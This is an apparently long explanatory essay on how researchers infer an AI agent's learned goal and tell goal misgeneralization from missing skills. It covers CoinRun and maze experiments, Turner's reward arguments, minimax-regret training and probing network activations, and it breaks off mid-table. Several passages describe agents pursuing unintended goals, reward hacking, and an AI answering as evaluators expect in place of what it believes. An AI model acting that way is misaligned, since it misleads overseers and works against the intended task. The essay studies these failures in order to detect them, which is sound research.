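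A larger difficulty is that the part called a reward model may not contain everything that acts as an objective. A planner with a limited horizon often needs estimates of what happens beyond it, and by Lemma 1 these estimates can have the same effect as a shaped reward. Ngo and colleagues mention that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired human concepts such as king safety. A program that gives weight to king safety could be using it to estimate its chances of winning, or it could value king safety for its own sake. In ordinary games, the two would be hard to tell apart.

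Q-learning is an intermediate case. Its estimates have to match observed returns, but each one combines a reward's size with its distance. An estimate of 0.9 for stepping right from cell 2 could represent a coin worth 1 two steps away, or a coin worth 0.9 in the next cell.

Many agents are a single network that turns observations into actions, with no separate parts. Ngo and colleagues argue that such a network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans within its weights. They say it is an important open question how much existing networks do this.

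### Reward as a cause rather than a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues against treating the learned objective as a reward function that might or might not match the training reward, as the discussion so far has done. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, shaping the agent as a chisel shapes wood, so there is no reason to expect the agent to want reward.

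In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has probably been processing information about rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself, because training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek button presses.

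Turner also considers the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. He replies that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal, and also for reaching red objects if the goal is the only red object. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. His reply is close to the argument from training scores, with the reward signal as one more possible objective.

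By itself, though, the reply supports neither side. If the score doesn't distinguish robots that want reward from robots that want tidy rooms, we can't use it to predict which kind training will produce. Turner's prediction that the robot will care about rubbish also depends on the claim that reward strengthens computations already active in the network, and that early in training these are more likely to concern rubbish than reward. That claim about inductive bias needs separate evidence.

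Turner argues that proofs that reinforcement learning converges to an optimal policy don't apply to agents in the real world. If they did, an agent would be certain to learn the policy that maximises its reward, and it would hardly matter whether it wanted the reward. For example, if drugs on the other side of the world had a very high reward, a method that was certain to converge would eventually send the agent there to take them. But an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible agent explores that thoroughly. The convergence proof for Q-learning has the same limit.

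In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. An agent that plans with a learned reward model, by contrast, does search for actions with high predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two positions are compatible if each applies to a different kind of agent. Turner has also become less confident about language models. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he accepts that they already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

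The question of what objective an agent has learned still makes sense on Turner's view, because an agent shaped by reward may steer towards some outcomes over others. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that shapes an agent from the target states that the agent acts to bring about. It points out that when training ends, the shaping stops but the agent continues to act towards its target states.

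Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. This suggests a way to test for one kind of target. A developer could place a real coin at one end of the corridor and switch off the robot's reward sensor there, then leave the other end empty but have the sensor give a false reading. A robot that chose the coin might not care about the sensor's reading, or it might want that reading and not have realised that the sensor was off.

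## Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

When a trained agent fails in a new situation, its developer has to decide whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or lacks a skill it needs. Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the two apart. All of them rely on assumptions about which goals an agent might have, and watching the agent can't confirm those assumptions.

### The behavioural objective

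In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) informally define a system's *behavioural objective* as the objective its behaviour appears to optimise. They also give what they call a more formal definition: "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning".

The definition of a behavioural objective relies on a "perfect" method of inferring reward but leaves "perfect" undefined. Unlimited data would not be enough, because the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already knows the agent's whole policy and still can't exclude any reward function. A perfect method would also need the agent's planner and a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. Under this definition, then, an agent has a definite behavioural objective only after someone has made assumptions about its planner.

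Hubinger and colleagues recognise that this means even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, because it perfectly optimises a reward for behaving like a bottle cap. This is the same reward as in the greedy pair. They call such an objective neither interesting nor useful, and they expect a more meaningful one from a system that searches internally for options that score well. But they stress that whether a system does this depends on its internal structure, so we can't tell from its behaviour which kind of objective it has.

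In their example of a tie between objectives, an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, so a reward of 1 for reaching a door always agrees with a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent might navigate reliably to either the doors or the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it still navigates well, so the natural conclusion is that it learned the wrong objective.

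### Experiments with trained agents

Langosco and colleagues produced failures like this in trained neural networks. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than the training reward. In a *capability failure*, it acts incompetently. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a skilled agent can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents.

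Their best-known experiment uses an altered version of CoinRun. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and was then tested on levels with the coin elsewhere. It still got past enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see coins would miss the coin. Even the agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level in training missed it less often than that, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

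The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. Another test by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the agent was simply moving right. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable to see whether the agent was heading for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall.

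In one maze experiment, an agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

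The training reward in the second maze didn't distinguish colour from shape, so whether the agent misgeneralized depends on what the developer wanted. It misgeneralized if the developer wanted lines, but behaved as intended if the developer wanted yellow things.

In the last experiment, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys in the corner of the screen, where the game displays the ones the agent already has.

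Langosco and colleagues describe this agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible. But its goal might instead be to open chests, and it might overestimate how much another key will help, as it would if it had been trained only on levels where keys were scarce. Its attempts to pick up the display look more like a mistake about how the game works than a goal.

### Agents and devices

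To make their distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The policy may be an *agent*, which pursues some reward function, or a *device*, which follows a fixed rule without a goal. The probability of a trajectory τ under each explanation is an average over the possible reward functions R or devices d:

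p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than the device explanation.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20×20 grid. Each accessible cell had one allowed reward, which gave 1 for reaching that cell and 0 otherwise. A device's only input was the type of cell directly ahead of it. They generated the paths by rule, rather than from trained networks, to imitate four kinds of policy.

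| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start unless it meets the familiar route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the two middle columns, lower numbers mean a better explanation. A gap of 15 means the path is about three million times as probable under one explanation as under the other. The agent explanation fits direct routes well because a single target cell accounts for every step. The test therefore classifies the second policy as goal misgeneralization and the third as a capability failure, as intended.

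These answers depend on the list of allowed rewards. Suppose the list also included, for every device, a reward of 1 for doing whatever that device does. An agent with that reward would behave like the device, so every policy would perfectly pursue one of the allowed goals. If these new rewards received half of the prior weight, divided among them in the same way as among the devices, the wandering policy's probability of being an agent would rise from 0.07 to about 0.35. If they received all the weight, both explanations would fit every path equally well, and every policy would have a 0.5 probability of being an agent. A prior that especially favoured the reward for the wandering policy's own behaviour could make the agent explanation more probable than the device explanation.

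Excluding such rewards is sensible, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It also affects less trivial cases, such as the one-step planner that paced between two cells of the corridor. That planner was pursuing a reward that gave each cell a different score. No reward for reaching a single cell explains its pacing, so this test would probably classify it as a device.

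Langosco and colleagues mention another way to define p(τ | R): train an agent on R and record what it does. This avoids choosing a simplified planner, but it would need far too much computation, and it wouldn't always distinguish the two goals that matter. In the original CoinRun levels, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end give the same values at the same moments. If the training used only those levels, either reward would produce the same networks with the same probabilities, so nothing the agent did afterwards would be evidence for one reward over the other.

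*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open how low reward must be to count as "low". Langosco and colleagues accept that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. So for the games, they proposed a plausible objective for each agent and noted that other objectives might also explain the behaviour.

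### Skills that a model retains

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, avoid priors over rewards by asking what else the model could easily do. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it would perform the task well there after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training. The tuning has to be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning.

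Under this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour there is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The capability requirement is added to Langosco and colleagues' definition. A model that could not carry out the intended task has a capability failure, however purposeful its behaviour looks. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

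Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. During training, it learns to follow an expert bot that visits them in the right order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it too and collected more and more negative reward, even though its inputs included that reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. They classify the first case as goal misgeneralization and the second as a capability failure.

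Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and it leaves a lot to judgement, such as how much tuning counts as quick. The other goal also has to be non-trivial, because every model is consistent with the goal of doing what it already does. Even when tuning works, it may not be clear what changed. If a few hundred episodes teach a robot to go to coins, they may have changed its goal or taught it to recognise coins. The CoinRun result for 2% of levels doesn't settle this, because it came from agents trained on the mixed levels from the start, not from quickly tuning an agent that already ignored coins.

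Another of their examples is hard to classify for a similar reason. An agent earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. It learns continuously, without resets. As it gets better at chopping, it usually cuts down nearly every tree, and its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues describe its temporary goal as chopping trees as fast as possible. Its behavior fits equally well with the goal of collecting as much wood as possible over its lifetime, if it hasn't yet learned how the trees grow back.

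### The agent may be wrong about the world

Both the key collector and the tree chopper might have the intended goal and a mistaken belief. The CoinRun agent might also want the coin and wrongly expect to find it on the right. The permeable wall doesn't count against this explanation, since an agent that hasn't found its coin at the wall might well keep looking further right. Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent trained on a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" in another position, and if that happened here, the agent lacked a skill.

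A simple choice shows how closely beliefs and goals can imitate each other. A robot knows that there is a coin to its left or to its right, but it can't see which, and it can search only one side. Let q be its probability that the coin is on the right, and let v_R and v_L be the values it places on finding a coin on the right and on the left. It goes right if

q × v_R > (1 − q) × v_L.

Suppose one robot values a coin at 1 on either side and is 90% sure that the coin is on the right. Going right then has an expected value of 0.9 and going left 0.1. A second robot thinks both sides are equally likely but values a coin on the right at 1.8 and one on the left at 0.2, which gives the same expected values. Both robots go right, the first because of an unusual belief and the second because of an unusual preference.

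Giving the robots a clue about where the coin is wouldn't help us tell them apart. Each favors the right by 9 to 1. If both interpret the clue correctly, it multiplies their odds that the coin is on the right by the same factor, so the two ratios stay equal. For instance, a clue that makes the left nine times as likely as before, relative to the right, leaves both robots with no preference between the sides.

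Evidence can separate more extreme cases. A robot that wants only to reach the right-hand end will go there even when it knows the coin is on the left, whereas a robot that wants the coin will not. But the developer has to be sure the robot has understood where the coin is. The coin was visible on the CoinRun agent's screen, and the agent may have ignored it because it didn't care about coins or because it had never needed to learn what they look like.

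### What training behaviour reveals about new situations

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much this uncertainty about beliefs matters even when the goal is known. They assume that an AI system chooses what is best for that goal according to its own model of the world, and that it is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in its training environment. They then ask what an observer can predict about its choices after something in the environment changes.

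In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B.

Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. The table shows each type's reading on a blood pressure marker and whether each treatment works.

| Patient type | Marker | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | works | fails |
| 2 | 0 | works | fails |
| 3 | 0 | fails | works |
| 4 | 1 | works | works |
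| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment A works for 60% of these patients and treatment B for 40%, so a competent AI chooses A. If every patient also takes a drug that sets the marker to 1, nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose marker was already 1. But the training data contain no information about how the other three types respond to treatment when their marker is 1.

Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match the training data exactly. In one, A now works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose A and an AI with the second would choose B, although both want patients to recover and behaved identically in training.

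Types 1 and 4 give A a lead of 0.2, because A works for both and B for only one. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients and could all favour A or all favour B. A's lead is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a general test. When the AI has no other information about the patient, an observer can rule out B if and only if

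P_A(works, marker 1) > P_B(works, marker 1) + P_B(marker 0),

where each P is a probability in training under that treatment. The left-hand side is the worst case for A after the change, and the right-hand side is the best case for B. Here they are 0.4 and 0.8, so the test fails. If 90% of patients had already had a marker of 1, and A's lead among them had still been 0.2, the remaining 10% could not have reversed it, and the observer could have ruled out B.

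Predictions become more precise if the AI is also grounded in other environments (Theorem 2). But if the AI knows that some part of the environment has changed and nobody knows how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in training (Theorem 3).

These theorems assume that the observer knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own notion of health, which may differ from the one its developers measure. If the observer doesn't know how the two are related, training behaviour again gives no information about the AI's choices in the new environment. If the AI's notion agrees with the developers' measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure indicates health, the lower bound on A's lead is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the goal is known.

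So a surprising choice in a new environment is weak evidence of a wrong goal. An AI that switched to treatment B might no longer have recovery as a goal, or it might have recovery as its only goal and be using the second world model.

### Whether the two failures separate in practice

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, doubts that the distinction is as clear in practice as in theory, because a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. She gives the example of a system that learned to classify tumours as malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph. One could say it competently pursues the goal of detecting rulers, but a hospital would say it is bad at detecting cancer and would be unlikely to use it.

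Hadshar also quotes an interview with Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind the anti-expert example. Krakovna said that the behaviour in such examples could generalise in several coherent ways, and that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal". The system might just be following a bad heuristic. She thought a proper diagnosis would need better tools for looking inside networks.

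In some agents, having a wrong goal and lacking a skill depend on each other. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that plan by imagining a target situation and then trying to reach it. They sometimes imagine impossible targets and pursue them. Zhao adds a component that estimates whether the agent can reach a target and rejects the ones it can't. Pursuing an unreachable target looks like having a wrong goal, but the agent must understand its own abilities to recognise that the target is unreachable. Zhao therefore expects better estimates to reduce both failures.

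The distinction is still useful. The end-seeker in the corridor and a robot with a broken wheel need different repairs, and most people would agree on which one has the wrong goal. It is harder to tell when an agent acts purposefully and could be either mistaken or pursuing a different goal, as in most published examples of goal misgeneralization.

### What more varied training can settle

If the training environments don't distinguish between two objectives, an obvious remedy is to add environments in which the objectives lead to different behaviour. Variety in other respects is not enough. CoinRun's 100,000 levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

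In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, one agent's training lacked variety because the episodes were too short. The agent collects apples, which earn reward, while monsters chase it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but protect it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

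Rare exceptions during training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, so that going to the corner no longer always led to it. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why this can happen. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere (Theorem 1). That policy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each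 distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

In the five-cell corridor, for example, if the coin is at the left-hand end in 1% of episodes, the coin-seeker averages a return of 0.9 and the end-seeker averages 0.891. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return could produce either agent.

Their remedy is to choose the training levels adversarially. *Minimax regret* training minimizes the policy's largest regret across levels. An adversary facing the end-seeker would always put the coin on the left, raising the end-seeker's regret from 0.009 to 0.9.

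By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels deployment contains. This is easy to prove when the agent can see which level it is in, because some policy is then optimal in every level and so has no regret. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture.

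Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in grid mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. Standard training on a fixed distribution of mazes produced agents that went to the corner. Existing methods that search for high-regret levels were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they did not always find a minimax policy.

The guarantee relies on two assumptions, which the paper states. Developers must be able to train in levels that distinguish the goals once the method finds them, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The first assumption fails if the simulator can't produce such levels. The second may fail because developers often write a reward with ordinary situations in mind. If the reward is wrong in the unusual levels, the adversary will train the agent thoroughly on the wrong reward.

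Another approach is to predict which objective an agent will learn in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and examines whether an agent's behaviour can be predicted from its pipeline. Developers could use reliable predictions to infer something about the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

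Some ambiguities remain after any amount of variety, because the feedback would be the same either way. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about weather reports, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers can't observe. The AI might report what it believes or give the answer its evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators are always right during training, both approaches earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct.

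Suppose, though, that developers could observe everything and train a robot in every possible environment until it always collected the coin. Like the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, they would be unable to tell a robot that tries to collect coins from one that tries to avoid them and always fails. This would not matter while the robot stayed the same, but it would if someone changed part of it to improve its planning, because better planning would help the first robot collect coins and the second avoid them.

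## Whether looking inside the agent settles the question

A developer who only watches a robot cannot tell whether it seeks coins or tries to avoid them and always fails. But Theorem 1 is about policies, and the two kinds of robot could run different programs. The developer has the program, which is the network's weights, and often has training records that include saved copies of the network. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong proposes using this kind of direct access to assign different preferences to two programs, even if their outputs are identical.

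### Alice's poker program

Armstrong's example, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, is set in the last round of a poker game. Alice has four tens, and only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has raised the bet and played the hand with great confidence. Alice can call, matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and lose the hand. She may want the money, or she may want Bob to win so that he is in a good mood when she flirts with him later.

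If Alice calls in a poker game, she may want to win and expect to win, or she may want to lose and expect to lose. Asking her might not help, because people often lie about attraction and poker.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes Alice as a short program. It contains two estimates of her chance of winning. The first, h₁, assumes that Bob's cards are random. Alice can't see 45 of the cards, so Bob could have any of 990 pairs, and h₁ is about 0.999. The second, h₂, is based on Bob's behaviour. Suppose it is 0.2 when he looks this confident. The program combines them,

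P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂,

and calls if P is above 0.5. Another version calls if P is below 0.5. The table shows what each version does when a is 1 or 0.

| Alice calls if P is | a | P | Action | Natural description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | call | wants to win, expects to win |
| above 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | fold | wants to win, expects to lose |
| below 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | fold | wants to lose, expects to win |
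| below 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | call | wants to lose, expects to lose |

Two versions of Alice call, but for opposite motives. The code seems to show why each one calls, because the value of `a` gives her belief and the direction of the comparison gives her motive.

These two versions would act differently with other cards, but a program that always matches the first one is easy to write. It sets Q = 1 − P and calls if Q is below 0.5. Q could be Alice's estimate of her chance of losing, in which case she still wants to win, or her estimate of her chance of winning, in which case she wants to lose and has her beliefs exactly backwards. The arithmetic is the same either way, so her motive depends on what Q stands for, and a programmer could have given it either name.

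Armstrong accepts that the names need support. He thinks the name of h₁ is fairly safe, because h₁ rises as Alice's cards improve. We know only that h₂ falls when Bob looks confident. (The essay states the opposite once, but the example works only this way.) If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, a low h₂ might mean she expects to win, and a version that folds when h₂ is low would be folding in order to lose.

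The name "chance of winning" would be easier to justify if h₂ learned, moving in the right direction each time Bob showed his cards, or if it rose when Alice's cards were better. A training record could help, since it may show how a component changed in response to evidence.

But accuracy isn't always a good guide to what a component is for. Armstrong's other example is the game Codenames, where Alice has to guess which word her partner means. Bob says "aquatic" to mean "dolphin", but Alice's map of his associations puts "New York" closest to "aquatic". Her map gets worse with each new example. On its own, the map might be better named "the opposite of Bob's associations", in which case Alice could be losing on purpose. Armstrong would still call it a bad model of Bob if it belonged to a larger model that Alice used whenever she dealt with him. The right name depends on how a component connects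 to everything else, and someone has to judge which connections matter.

### Three levels of access

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers its whole policy. *White-box* knowledge also covers the algorithm, including its modules and how they connect, but not what the modules mean. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify, for example, which module contains the beliefs, which contains the preferences and which selects actions.

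Many algorithms produce the same policy, because anyone can add steps that have no effect on the output. Armstrong thinks favoring simplicity is a very effective way to choose among these algorithms, since it rules out the ones with useless steps. The developer of a neural network doesn't need a simplicity criterion for this, because the weights already specify the algorithm.

He argues that simplicity doesn't help us choose the right labels. Suppose an agent's observations feed into two modules, beliefs and preferences, and both of these feed into an action selector. If we swap the labels on the first two modules, the diagram keeps its shape. We could also treat both modules as wires that pass information along, and count the rest of the agent as the action selector. This division is simpler than the sensible one because we don't have to describe where one module ends and the next begins.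 It is nearly the same as the indifferent planner from the simplicity theorem. If we instead count the whole agent as the preferences module, the result resembles the greedy planner.

To rule out such labels, Armstrong adds *structural assumptions*, which extend the idea of normative assumptions to beliefs and other parts of an agent. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so observations should affect the preferences module less. For people, he would add many more, including that a red face and shouting indicate anger. He describes an optimistic scenario, in which a few assumptions are enough to sort a brain into plausible modules, and a pessimistic one, in which preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many examples can't separate them.

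The assumption about slow change would be crude for a trained network. Its weights don't change at all after training, but they contain its skills as well as any goals it has.

### Whether preferences are part of the program

One reader objected that simplicity might favour sensible modules. A program that reuses a few well-chosen modules is shorter than one that repeats the same code, and describing the boundaries between modules adds little length. Armstrong replied that the modules that make a program shortest probably aren't the ones that best separate preferences from everything else.

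The reader then gave the example of hockey teams changing ends after the first period, which is much easier to describe if you keep what each team wants separate from how it plays. Armstrong answered that people have a built-in ability to interpret other minds, which makes this division seem simpler than it might be for a machine. But he conceded that the reader could be right and thought the question was worth investigating empirically.

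The hockey example is persuasive because the same skills serve one goal in the first period and another in the second. A network that has to fetch a different object in each episode might likewise benefit from keeping its goal separate from its skills, but a robot that always seeks the same coin has less to gain. Even a separate goal module could have the wrong sign. We could describe each team as hating to score in the opposite net and always doing the reverse of what it wants, and that description would need only a slightly longer program.

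Another reader suggested that preferences might be something onlookers calculate from many of the program's parameters, using a formula the program itself never uses, and so might not be in the program at all. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, just as people use them to interpret each other. He added that the programmer could label the variables, but that someone else's labels might be clearer or more useful.

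Accepting this reply means giving up the hope of simply finding the right label in the code. Finding numbers that look like rewards isn't enough either. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to preferences over behaviour. The numbers also need a rule for combining them over time. A developer who found a table of numbers inside a robot would therefore still have to find out how the robot used them.

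### An actor and a critic that disagree

CoinRun is a real case of this. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an *actor-critic* method, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. After training, the critic's estimates no longer affect what the agent does.

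To find out what the critic's value estimates depended on, Langosco and colleagues compared them for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. They also measured which parts of the image most affected the estimates, and the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

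The actor, however, did not aim for the wall, since the agent went through it all 114 times it was permeable. Someone who searched the network for a part that scores situations would find the critic and wrongly predict that the agent would stop at the wall or return to it.

So the agent contains two candidates for its learned objective. The critic's is reaching the wall, and the actor's is moving right. The actor's is the better guide to behaviour because the actor makes the decisions. The critic's scores may not be an objective at all. During training, a coin came soon after the agent reached the wall, so a high estimate there was a correct prediction. If the scores are only predictions, the critic has an outdated belief, like the one-step planner whose scores for each cell became wrong when the coin moved.

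### Reading goals from raw weights

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by very different means, and that a goal may depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow.

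Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of random points. They then trained a *probe*, a second classifier, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful result, neither a linear nor a non-linear probe did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, though they accept that the probes' own inductive bias could be responsible for the result.

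The experiment can't show that the weights lack the information. If the two tasks require different dividing lines, a network's answers on a few test points would reveal which task it had learned, and those answers depend only on its weights and the points.

A tiny two-layer network shows how a probe can miss such information. The network multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. With weights (2, 3) or (−2, −3), it outputs "yes" for positive inputs, and with (2, −3) or (−2, 3), it outputs "yes" for negative ones. The product of w₁ and w₂ separates the first two pairs of weights from the last two, but no weighted sum of them does. In a network with many weights, a probe would have to find which of a huge number of combinations matter.

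Large networks have even more ways to arrange the same computation, so this difficulty probably gets worse with size. But it arises because the probe has to work on a thousand separately trained networks, while a developer usually wants to understand only one. They can run that network and study its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The linear classifiers also didn't plan or act, and their "goals" were only the tasks they had been trained on. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what developers could learn from a large agent.

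### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had more success with activations. They studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right. In other mazes, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Three measures of distance predicted where it would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese.

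The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test this, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

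They could also redirect the agent by setting one activation, out of 32,768 at that stage, to a high value. The agent often went towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

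The edit resembles a test that Abel and Ho describe from animal psychology. Experimenters move the water in a maze, and if a rat soon stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit. Here the edit changed only the network's internal representation of where the cheese was, and the network took a different route without further training.

Mini and colleagues call the channels they found "goal representations", but the channels track where the cheese is, which sounds more like a belief. When editing the channels sends the agent to a different location, the agent may have a new goal, or it may have the same goal as before and a false belief about where the cheese is.

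Another of their edits has the same ambiguity. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, as if it no longer wanted any. But they found that the subtraction often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding the vector didn't change how often the agent chose the cheese, which would be odd if the vector measured how much the agent wanted it.

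The channels do help show whether an agent that ignores a coin or a piece of cheese can recognise it, which behaviour alone did not. In this maze agent, the cheese's location is available halfway through the network, so the agent is unlikely to be going to the corner because it can't detect the cheese, although later layers might still lose the information.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban without a built-in model of the game. They first proposed that a planning network might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which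 the agent will next push a box off it.

Linear probes trained on the network's activations at that square predicted these facts far better than probes trained only on the board, so the network had probably worked out much of the plan itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Then they tested whether the network used these plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the network plan the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made similar edits with vectors from untrained random probes.

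| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
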